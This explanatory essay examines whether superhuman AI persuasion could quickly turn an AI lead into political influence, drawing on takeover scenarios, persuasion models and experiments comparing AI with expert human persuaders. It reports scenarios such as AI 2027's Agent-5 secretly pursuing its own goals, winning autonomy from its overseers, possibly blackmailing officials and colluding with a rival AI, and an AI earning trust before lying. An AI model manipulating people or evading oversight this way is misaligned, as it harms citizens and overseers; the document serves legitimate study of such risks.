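# Superhuman persuasion and negotiation as a fast route from an AI lead to political influence

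## The argument that an AI lead could yield political influence before anything is built

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to outdo the best human persuaders at changing what people believe or do. Superhuman negotiation is the ability to reach agreements on better terms than the best human negotiators could. Both come up in debates about what a country, a company or an AI system could do with a capability lead, which is how far one actor's AI is ahead of its rivals', measured in ability or in months.

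Most ways of turning an AI lead into power require building physical things. A better missile design is of little use until a factory produces the missile, and the same is true of designs for power plants, robots and data centres. The buildout lag is the time needed to turn designs into physical things. Persuasion and negotiation work on people and institutions that already exist, so some writers on AI think they could bring political influence sooner. Political influence means getting governments, officials or voters to decide differently than they otherwise would. The argument concerns AI systems more capable than today's, and its best-known statements are in essays, forum posts and fictional scenarios.

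### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An actor whose AI is well ahead in general is also ahead in persuading and bargaining, and in the planning behind both.
2. Persuading and bargaining need no new factories. They need computers to run the AI and some channel to the people concerned.
3. Political decisions command armies, budgets and laws that already exist.
4. Therefore the leader can gain political influence before the buildout lag has passed.

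The first premise assumes that persuasion will improve along with other AI skills. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* groups it with weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence, and expects all of them to pass human experts quickly once AI can improve itself. But persuasion could lag behind the others. A commenter on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that evolution has shaped human minds for persuading one another far more than for doing mathematics, which leaves less room to exceed the human level. A persuader may also wait a long time to learn whether an attempt worked, whereas a program can check a proof at once. The same commenter concedes that language models already argue well enough to cast doubt on this reasoning.

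Few people dispute the third premise. A president can deploy an existing army by signing an order. But the order still depends on ministers, officers, courts and legislators, any of whom may resist it.

The argument concerns how soon an AI lead could yield political influence, and leaves open how much. That influence would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used military history to argue that an AI lead could yield this larger advantage. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had stood 30 years before. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be worth as much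 as a 30-year lead was then. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more. Persuasion could yield its smaller advantage sooner, because the technologies in his examples, steamships and aircraft, had to be built first.

### From Bostrom to Amodei

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included persuasion among six "superpowers" that might let an AI take control of the world. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help an AI to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom also argued that these skills were likely to come together, because an AI that was good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked.

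Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For persuasion, that would mean outdoing every party, advertiser and foreign ministry put together. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

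Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, worked with a much lower bar. His post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, describes six kinds of tool:

- analysers that test and target propaganda;
- feeds that select what people read;
- chatbots retrained to promote a view;
- coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next;
- drugs that make people more suggestible;
- inputs that make a target agree to a request, which he thought would work on AI systems rather than on humans, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it.

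Weak versions of most of these already existed, and he thought improving them would not require human-level AI. Language models could cheaply measure something as nuanced as a user's ideology, and a system with access to millions of conversations could learn what works on similar people far faster than earlier propagandists did. He thought even small gains would matter, and that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be "a big deal". Yet he expected progress to be gradual, defences to improve alongside it, and the overall shift to be modest.

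Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post of 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He gave no evidence for this ordering. If he is right, whoever leads in AI could gain political influence while their AI is still too weak to design much of what a factory might build. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a different worry, that a model in conversation with the whole world might "accidentally" take over by subtly convincing people of something nobody had intended. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people hard to persuade.

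*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates the argument. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent-5 that secretly serves its own goals. In November 2027 Agent-5 wins more autonomy from the committee that oversees it. By December it is advising powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5's influence then helps bring about an industrial buildout in 2028. It convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, the government waives regulations in special economic zones, and by the end of the year the zones' factories are producing a million robots a month.

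AI 2027 explicitly declines to assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, and AI 2027 says the plot would hold even if it were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the story easier to believe, but it also means the plot depends less on persuasive skill than on an adviser too useful to give up, a committee that had already decided to trust it, and fear of China.

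Diplomacy in *AI 2027* works similarly. Before the endings divide, China is two months behind and short of computing power, and it seeks an arms control treaty without success. Later, in the ending with Agent-5, the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, partly because he fears that American AI could bring about regime change, and the President turns him down. The American bargaining power here comes from what the lead could later produce, before the buildout has happened, rather than from skilled negotiation. Skilled negotiation appears only in 2028, when the two countries' AIs reach their own agreement at the humans' expense.

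Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, brought the argument into a policy essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI instances more capable than any Nobel laureate, and lists four tools its owner might use to seize power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Only the weapons clearly require large-scale manufacturing. He calls the AI adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany by diplomacy and war, and supposes that it would improve how the other three tools are used and devise new ones.

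His claim about propaganda is stronger than Kokotajlo's. He thinks a personalised AI that came to know its users over months or years could probably convert many or even most people to any ideology. He cites as early signs "AI psychosis", in which chatbots feed users' delusions, and people's attachments to AI companions. These examples show strong effects on some users, but they don't show that an AI could control most of a population. Altman told Cowen that the psychosis problem was "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". The time required also weakens the argument that persuasion is a fast route to influence, since getting to know users for years may take at least as long as building a factory.

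Amodei considers whether nuclear weapons would protect a country against such an owner. AI might be able to locate nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack early-warning satellites. He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over countries, without a clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. Deterrence depends on an act that everyone can recognise, and a gradual change of opinion involves no such act. He acknowledges that none of this may be feasible. Surveillance on that scale also requires access to a country's communications, which its own government has but a foreign power would have to obtain by breaking in.

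### Persuasion, manipulation, bargaining and coercion

An actor can change someone's decision in four ways, and they differ in what they act on.

Persuasion changes what people believe or want by giving them reasons, evidence or appeals that they can examine for themselves. Manipulation does so by bypassing their judgement, for example with falsehoods, a hidden source or pressure on a known weakness. Bargaining changes what the target gains by agreeing, without changing its beliefs. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails, and an agreement is worth making if it yields a surplus over the sum of those options. Coercion is a threat to make refusal worse for the target than it would otherwise have been. A state is bargaining if it offers cheap AI services in return for a vote at the United Nations, and coercing if it threatens to cut off services that a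 ministry has come to depend on.

Agent-5 uses all four. It gives senior officials excellent advice, plays down arguments against its own interests, trades favours between senators, and might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it were certain it wouldn't be caught.

Whether a machine can manipulate without intending to is partly a matter of definition. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes one approach that counts any false or misleading output as deception, whatever the system intends. This approach avoids assumptions about machine minds but may sacrifice useful analytical tools. The broad definition is adequate for discussing political influence, because a minister misled by an AI makes the same decision whether or not the AI intended to mislead.

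The premise about factories doesn't apply equally to coercion, persuasion, manipulation and bargaining. Coercion requires a means of threatening others, which often has to be built first. Persuasion, manipulation and many bargains can start with what the AI leader already has.

### Who might hold the lead

A state, a company or an AI system acting for itself could hold the lead, and each starts with different assets. A state has legal authority at home and diplomats abroad, but other governments already distrust its messages. Amodei worries most about states, first the Chinese Communist Party and then democracies that are competitive in AI.

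Companies come lower on his list. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. In Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive secretly makes his company's AI loyal to himself. The AI writes his speeches and tilts social media feeds in his favour, an ally wins the 2028 presidential election, and Chinese diplomats come to negotiate with him before they meet the President. Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself does not take over. The scenario assumes a single company with a commanding lead, and by then the government has already given that company its rivals' computing power. The project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*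 (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and places two rivals only one month behind.

An AI acting for itself has no legal standing and must work through people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that it back many ambitious people and concentrate on those who make progress, because Lenin and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities. The post acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail, but argues that an AI could tolerate many failures.

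### What the influence depends on

Five factors determine how much influence an attempt yields:

- **Persuasive effect:** the average shift in an attitude or behaviour against a control group, in percentage points or points on a 0–100 scale.
- **Reach:** the share of the target population that actually receives and attends to the persuasion.
- **Persistence:** the share of the effect that is left at the moment of decision, after decay, the loss of the effect as time passes.
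- **Pivotality:** how far the people persuaded can change the outcome.
- **Opposition:** how much resistance the attempt provokes.

The first three multiply. In an electorate of N people,

votes moved = N × reach × effect × persistence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign reaches 20% of 10 million voters and shifts their vote by 5 percentage points, and that a quarter of that shift lasts until polling day. The campaign moves 10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 25,000 votes. If those voters switch between two candidates, the margin changes by 50,000, which is enough to decide a close race but not one with a gap of 400,000. If the campaign is exposed and this drives another 25,000 voters the opposite way, the two shifts cancel out.

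The calculation is different for elite persuasion, which targets the few people whose individual decisions bind a state. Suppose an adviser has a 50% chance of getting a minister's attention and, if successful, raises the chance that she signs a treaty by 20 percentage points. The adviser has then made her signature 10 points more likely overall, without having to persuade any voters.

Proponents expect a skilled AI to raise every factor. Altman said in October 2025 that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, which is a large potential audience, though most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics. Kastner imagines nudges all over the internet, tailored to each person's emotional triggers. Amodei argues that defending against AI propaganda will require comparably powerful AI, which the leader's rivals would by assumption lack.

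Sceptics reply that skill mainly increases the persuasive effect, and that several of the other factors may be small however skilled the persuader is. In the example above, a perfect persuader that reached only 2% of voters, with the same decay, would move 50,000 people, or 0.5% of the electorate. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts on similar grounds, though with low confidence, that control of social media algorithms would shift the balance of political power very far. Opposition may also grow as persuasion succeeds. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets out to answer a sceptic who describes something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice that something strange is happening, adapt and push back, whereas a computer has no defence against a new kind of attack.

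## Theoretical limits on how far a listener can be moved

Economists have modeled how far a sender can persuade a listener who reasons correctly. The sender wants the listener to take some action, and the listener wants to take it only if a certain claim is true. In these models, the outcome depends on what the listener already believed, what evidence the sender can produce, and whether the listener has reason to trust the sender, but not on the sender's eloquence.

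### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge's prior, her estimate of the chance of guilt before she sees any evidence, is 0.3. She convicts if her estimate rises to at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows all this and updates her estimate by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

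Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and makes no error of reasoning.

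The prosecutor is limited because a correct reasoner's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her prior. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have held the higher belief already. In the example, her belief rises to 0.5 in 60% of cases and falls to zero in 40%, which averages to her prior of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0).

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let p be the listener's prior, t her threshold, with p below t, and q the probability that she ends up acting. When she acts, her belief is at least t. When she doesn't, it is at least zero. Her average belief is therefore at least q × t, and it must equal p:

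q × t ≤ p, so q ≤ p/t.

For the judge, p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A hostile listener who has the same threshold but gives the claim a 5% chance of being true acts at most 10% of the time.

| Prior | Threshold | Acts if she learns the whole truth | Most a sender can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 5% | 5.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 5% | 50% |

The threshold depends on what the listener stands to lose. If she would lose c by acting on a false claim and d by ignoring a true one, she acts once her belief in the claim reaches c/(c + d). A listener who demands near certainty is hard to exploit, as the third row shows, but one who acts on small risks is much easier. Suppose a government would mobilise if it saw a 10% chance that its rival has a secret weapons programme, and it initially puts the chance at 5%. A sender could get it to mobilise up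 to half the time. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gives the American military this kind of warning about Chinese weapons.

The bound is an average over true and false claims, weighted by the listener's prior. The prosecutor convicts every guilty defendant but only three in seven innocent ones. A false claim put to the hostile listener with a threshold of 0.5 succeeds at most one time in 19. A sender who knows that the facts favour him can beat the average by revealing them, so an AI leader could use its better knowledge to pick causes that the facts support.

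A persuader sometimes gains nothing from designing the experiment that produces the listener's evidence. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. The bureaucrat works harder the better he expects the policy to be, but each equal rise in his expectations adds less effort than the one before. Good news therefore adds less effort than equally bad news removes, and the politician cannot expect to gain from any experiment if the two start with the same beliefs about the policy.

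Few political actors can commit to reporting whatever they find. But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who cannot commit never does better than one who can, so p/t is still an upper limit on the chance of persuading a listener who updates correctly. The limit also applies to long conversations, because the listener's final beliefs must average out to her prior however many messages she receives. The years of personalised contact that Amodei imagines would not in themselves raise the limit.

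The model has some laboratory support. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* reports a one-sender experiment in which senders chose noisy evidence and listeners followed their suggestions.

### Words that the listener cannot check

Much political persuasion consists of statements the listener can't verify. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can credibly report only the range in which the truth lies.

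Suppose an adviser knows how serious a military danger is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The government wants to match its spending to the danger, and the adviser always wants it to spend 0.1 more. If the government believed his figures, he would add 0.1 to each, and it would learn to disbelieve him. He can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The government then spends the midpoint of the range he names, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3 he would like spending of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the danger is on. If he wanted 0.25 more rather than 0.1, nothing he said would carry any information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, draws the general lesson that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

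Greater skill does not help the adviser, because the government discounts his words for his motive. The prosecutor would do even worse if he could only assert guilt, because he would assert it every time, the judge would ignore him, and his conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. Wolitzky notes that talk is equally useless for any speaker who always wants the same one of two actions. The power to commit to honest reporting is therefore valuable in many settings. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) calculates that, with two possible actions and many possible states of the world, commitment is worthless for only about a quarter of the possible combinations of preferences.

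A speaker with an obvious motive can still be believed on some points. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, find that such a speaker gains credibility by "degrading self-serving information". A seller who earns the same from either of two products cannot credibly say that both are excellent, but he can credibly say which is better, since he has nothing to gain from lying about it. In Wolitzky's worked example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI company selling two services to a ministry could likewise profit from saying frankly which one suits the ministry better.

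Evidence falls between proof and cheap talk when the sender might have tampered with it. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender who commissions a report and, with some probability, gets to influence what it says. They show that his payoff can drop suddenly as this probability rises. In the prosecutor's case, the drop comes at three in seven. Below that, he can offset the judge's suspicion by ordering a more accurate investigation, and still convict 60% of the time. Above it, even a perfect investigation leaves the judge thinking an incriminated defendant is more likely innocent than guilty, so she never convicts. The hostile listener can't be persuaded once the chance of tampering passes one in 19. A government that wants to persuade a distrustful foreign public would therefore need a source that the public is almost sure it hasn't tampered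 with.

### Competing senders

A rival with the opposite aim can lower the bound from p/t to p. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) analyses senders with directly opposed interests, such as environmental and corporate lobbyists who each commission expert reports for a politician. Any doubt the politician still has helps one side and hurts the other, and the side it hurts can commission evidence that removes it. For most preferences, the politician therefore learns the truth. The prosecutor's conviction rate then falls from 60% to 30%, and the success rate with the hostile listener falls from 10% to 5%.

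In the laboratory, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders together revealed more than a single sender did, and that the first of the two relied less on noisy evidence.

This protection requires rivals who can produce the evidence. Ravindran and Cui find that their result fails when senders can choose from only a very limited set of experiments, and that competition can then reduce what the listener learns. A large capability lead might have this effect if no other party could do the analysis needed to refute the leader's claims.

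Sometimes each sender knows only part of the truth, as when two sellers each know the quality of their own goods. A listener who picks whichever goods look best may not get honest reports. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* that she can get full disclosure, whatever her prior, if she commits in advance to a suitable rule for acting on the evidence. Wolitzky describes a cruder method for two advisers who both know the truth. The listener follows them when they agree and otherwise takes an action they both dislike, though he cautions that such an action may not exist. Either method would fail if the same AI secretly controlled both senders.

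### What could break the limits

Real listeners make mistakes that the models exclude, such as counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a person gives a claim a 5% chance and then meets five sources, each twice as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, her confidence should rise to 63%. If all five repeat a single original, it should rise to just under 10%. An influence operation that runs many fake accounts relies on people treating repeated claims as independent evidence. Mistakes can also work against a persuader, as when people ignore good evidence.

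A persuader who controls everything a person reads can reach the full p/t again, because competitors are silenced. Control alone does not let the persuader exceed p/t, since a listener who knows about it will allow for it. The bound fails when the listener doesn't know and mistakes a curated feed for a fair sample of the world.

A long record of accuracy can make an adviser persuasive even when the listener can't verify his claims. Suppose the hostile listener, whose prior is 5%, hears the claim from an adviser who may be either honest or determined to make her believe it. If she thinks the two are equally likely, his word raises her belief only to about 10%. If he then answers hundreds of smaller questions correctly and her doubt about his honesty shrinks to 1%, the same claim from him raises her belief to 84%. After years of useful advice, he can use that trust to tell a single lie. The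 record takes time to build, but an AI already in wide use may have much of it before anyone has a political reason to exploit it.

A sender may also change what a listener wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model excludes this, along with payments, but both are common in politics. If a minister comes to feel that inaction would be unforgivable, her threshold for acting might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. That would raise the bound for a prior of 5% from 10% to 50%, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Affection for a companion and loyalty to a group can have a similar effect.

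The models also require the listener to have a complete list of possibilities, with a probability for each. In the forum discussion *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggests applying the model to persuasive AI, but another contributor expects that drawing up such a list will be practically impossible in most cases. A person who meets an argument or scenario she had never considered has no prior for it, so the bound offers her little protection.

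### How high the ceiling might be

Real listeners differ from the ideal one, so the models do not establish how much a superhuman persuader could achieve. People who expect a high ceiling often argue from the best human persuaders. Each salesman, preacher or politician fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to someone, so a system that combined all their methods might succeed with nearly everyone. This argument is weaker the more the persuaders win over the same people. Suppose 20 persuaders can each win over 5% of the population. Combining their methods would still reach only 5% if they all win over the same credulous people, but 64% if their successes are independent and 100% if no two of them win over the same person. The system would also have to find the right approach for each person before a wrong one put them off. It might do this by first predicting how the person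 would react to different arguments.

Cult leaders can gain extreme influence over a few people. Charles Manson's followers committed murder for him. But he also used drugs, isolation and group pressure, which an AI could not easily apply through a screen, and he drew on people who were already willing to follow him. Recruitment figures suggest how much this selection matters. The sociologist Eileen Barker, in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), followed about a thousand people who were interested enough to attend the Unification Church's residential workshops around London in 1979. Some 90% of them did not join, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

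The "AI psychosis" that Amodei cites has led a few users to wreck their own lives. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users, or around 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the estimate does not separate people the chatbot made ill from people who were already ill. In many reported cases, the chatbot agreed with and elaborated on a belief the user brought to it, such as that he had made a great discovery. This is evidence that an AI can strengthen a belief that a person welcomes, but a political persuader would have to instil a belief of its own choosing, often in someone who doesn't want it. Those who believe the ceiling on persuasion is high expect more capable systems to affect more ordinary people, which is possible but remains a conjecture.

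Much of the case for a low ceiling comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people are not gullible by nature, because humans needed to learn from others without being exploited and so evolved what he calls open vigilance. They check a message against what they already think, weigh the reasons for it, and keep track of who is competent and who means them well. When people in experiments see another person's estimate, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it. Mercier also argues that many false beliefs are shallow. Of the many Americans who said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding abused children, nearly all did no more than talk about it or leave angry reviews online, though one man turned up with a rifle.

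Mercier provides strong evidence that crude propaganda rarely persuades people. This is weaker evidence that an AI adviser would fail to persuade them, because even vigilant people accept good arguments from sources that have proved competent and well disposed. A system that knew more than its users and was usually right could earn their trust honestly and later use it to mislead them.

The argument that evolution has already refined human persuasion also applies to resistance, since people who were easily exploited left fewer descendants. But both abilities evolved for face-to-face dealings in small groups, so evolution did not prepare listeners for a speaker who has read everything they have written and is talking to millions of others at once.

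Extra skill may also bring little in persuasion. Nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a competent child, whereas chess leaves room for a small elite to beat everyone else. Sceptics suspect that persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, because its results depend so much on circumstances. They argue that sales success comes mostly from finding the right customers and making many attempts, and that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, in conditions that suited them. However, a machine could make far more attempts than any salesman, and would not need to be more eloquent to benefit from them. The next section describes experiments that test the question of skill more directly by comparing AI systems with human persuaders.

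Societies may also adapt to each new way of gaining power, as the sceptic in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects. Readers have already become quicker to recognise AI-written text and ignore it. But adaptation takes time and usually begins after the new method has first succeeded. A defence that takes years to develop would come too late if an AI leader needs influence for only a few months, until its factories are running.

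### Moving enough people on enough decisions

To persuade anyone of anything, an AI would have to convince hostile listeners of false claims while informed opponents argued against it. The models rule this out for people who reason well, and Mercier's evidence makes it unlikely for most others. Political influence requires much less, because a sender who can choose his targets will look for people who are already close to acting. If a listener starts out 40% confident that acting is right and acts once she is 50% confident, the sender can get her to act up to 80% of the time, compared with 40% if she learns the whole truth.

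A persuader can also choose which decisions to target. Someone who makes twenty independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether a success changes the outcome depends on how close the decision is. In a legislature divided 51 to 49, the result is reversed if two members change sides, while a 70 to 30 division requires 21.

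## How persuasive AI systems are in conversation, and why

Several research teams have measured persuasive skill by having AI systems and humans argue for the same positions with similar listeners. In a 2026 contest, AI moved people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. The effect was mostly temporary. A shift of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

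In most of these experiments, a participant rates her agreement with a political statement, exchanges text messages with a persuader, and rates the statement again. To measure the persuasive effect, researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group, which typically chats about something neutral. Nearly all the participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

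### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, preregistered all four, committing to their methods before collecting data. Three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals and had a median conversation length of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a human or a machine.

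They recruited four kinds of human persuader and gave the more skilled ones strong reasons to try hard:

- 132 random laypeople earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- 87 selected laypeople had finished in roughly the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research and practised on real listeners.
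- 19 professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each, earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

The best performers among the selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more they persuaded people relative to the AI.

| Persuader | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
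|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI | 13.9 | – |

Subtracting the other rows from the AI's 13.9 does not give exactly the leads in the last column, because the figures draw on different sets of experiments. The 13.9 is an average over the first two experiments. The AI's leads over the first four groups come from an analysis that pools all three opinion experiments, and its lead over the coached debaters comes only from their own experiment. Within the first experiment, the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points.

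Of the original 56 debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They argued with it, read its instructions, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but in a direct comparison their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

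The AI's lead was largest among people who initially opposed a proposal. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI's lead over even the best human persuader suggests that persuasion is not like noughts and crosses, a comparison sceptics use to argue that extra skill soon stops helping. In the first two experiments, the best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average, which is a larger gap than the sceptics' view would predict. The differences among humans do give the sceptics some support. Debaters with years of competitive experience were only about one point more persuasive than amateurs selected for their talent, and the analysis could not detect any difference in skill between one elite debater and another.

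The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation about the charity, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More of the AI's listeners donated, and those who did gave more on average.

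### Why the AI won

A debater's typical message was 54 words long and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The estimated difference between its persuasive effect and that of the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

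The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it made, such as how long a hospital waiting list is. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Listeners rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7 points. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect.

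This is good evidence that quantity matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the claims, because slowing the AI also shortened its messages and gave listeners more time to think of objections. If the claims are the cause, each one might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

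The chat software also put the human debaters at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in text or start typing while waiting for a reply. A campaign that could paste in prepared answers might therefore do better.

At human speed, then, the AI was only as persuasive as a well-prepared expert. Its superhuman ability was producing relevant material quickly. That speed is useful in a text chat with a voter, but less so in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second.

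Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. This is a problem for Mercier's account of vigilant listeners, at least for details that few people could check during a chat. It also departs from models of cheap talk, in which listeners allow for the speaker's motive.

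### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 the team invited all the listeners back. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated their proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Effect immediately (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's effect had shrunk by about six-sevenths. The remainder was probably real, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, but the humans' remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over the humans had fallen from more than five points to 1.5.

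The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months after the charity experiment, when the listeners received another £1 and a new chance to give. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up. People who return to a survey may also differ from those who don't, although return rates in the opinion experiments were similar for AI and human persuaders. But the small lasting effect helps answer a common objection to such experiments, that participants tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who did that on the day would be unlikely to still be doing it many months later.

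Earlier experiments, described below, found that between a third and two-fifths of an AI's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that 14% remained after a median of ten months. Together, these results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, because losing 60% of the remaining effect every month would leave only 1% after five months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

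An actor seeking political influence therefore has good reason to persuade people shortly before they decide. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, a 12.9-point shift would shrink to about five points. An AI company could hold fourteen-minute conversations with ten million voters in the final week before an election, provided the voters agreed to talk. The same conversations would take about 1,400 full-time canvassers a year.

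Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow. Amodei is concerned about an AI that knows its users for months or years, and a single chat with a stranger is little evidence of how persuasive such an AI would be.

### Training, scale and accuracy

A capability lead helps a persuader only if better AI is more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues to find out what makes one AI system more persuasive than another. The table gives the main comparisons.

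| Change to the AI persuader | Gain in effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more | 3.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing each reply, for open models | 2.3 |
| A second model choosing each reply, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
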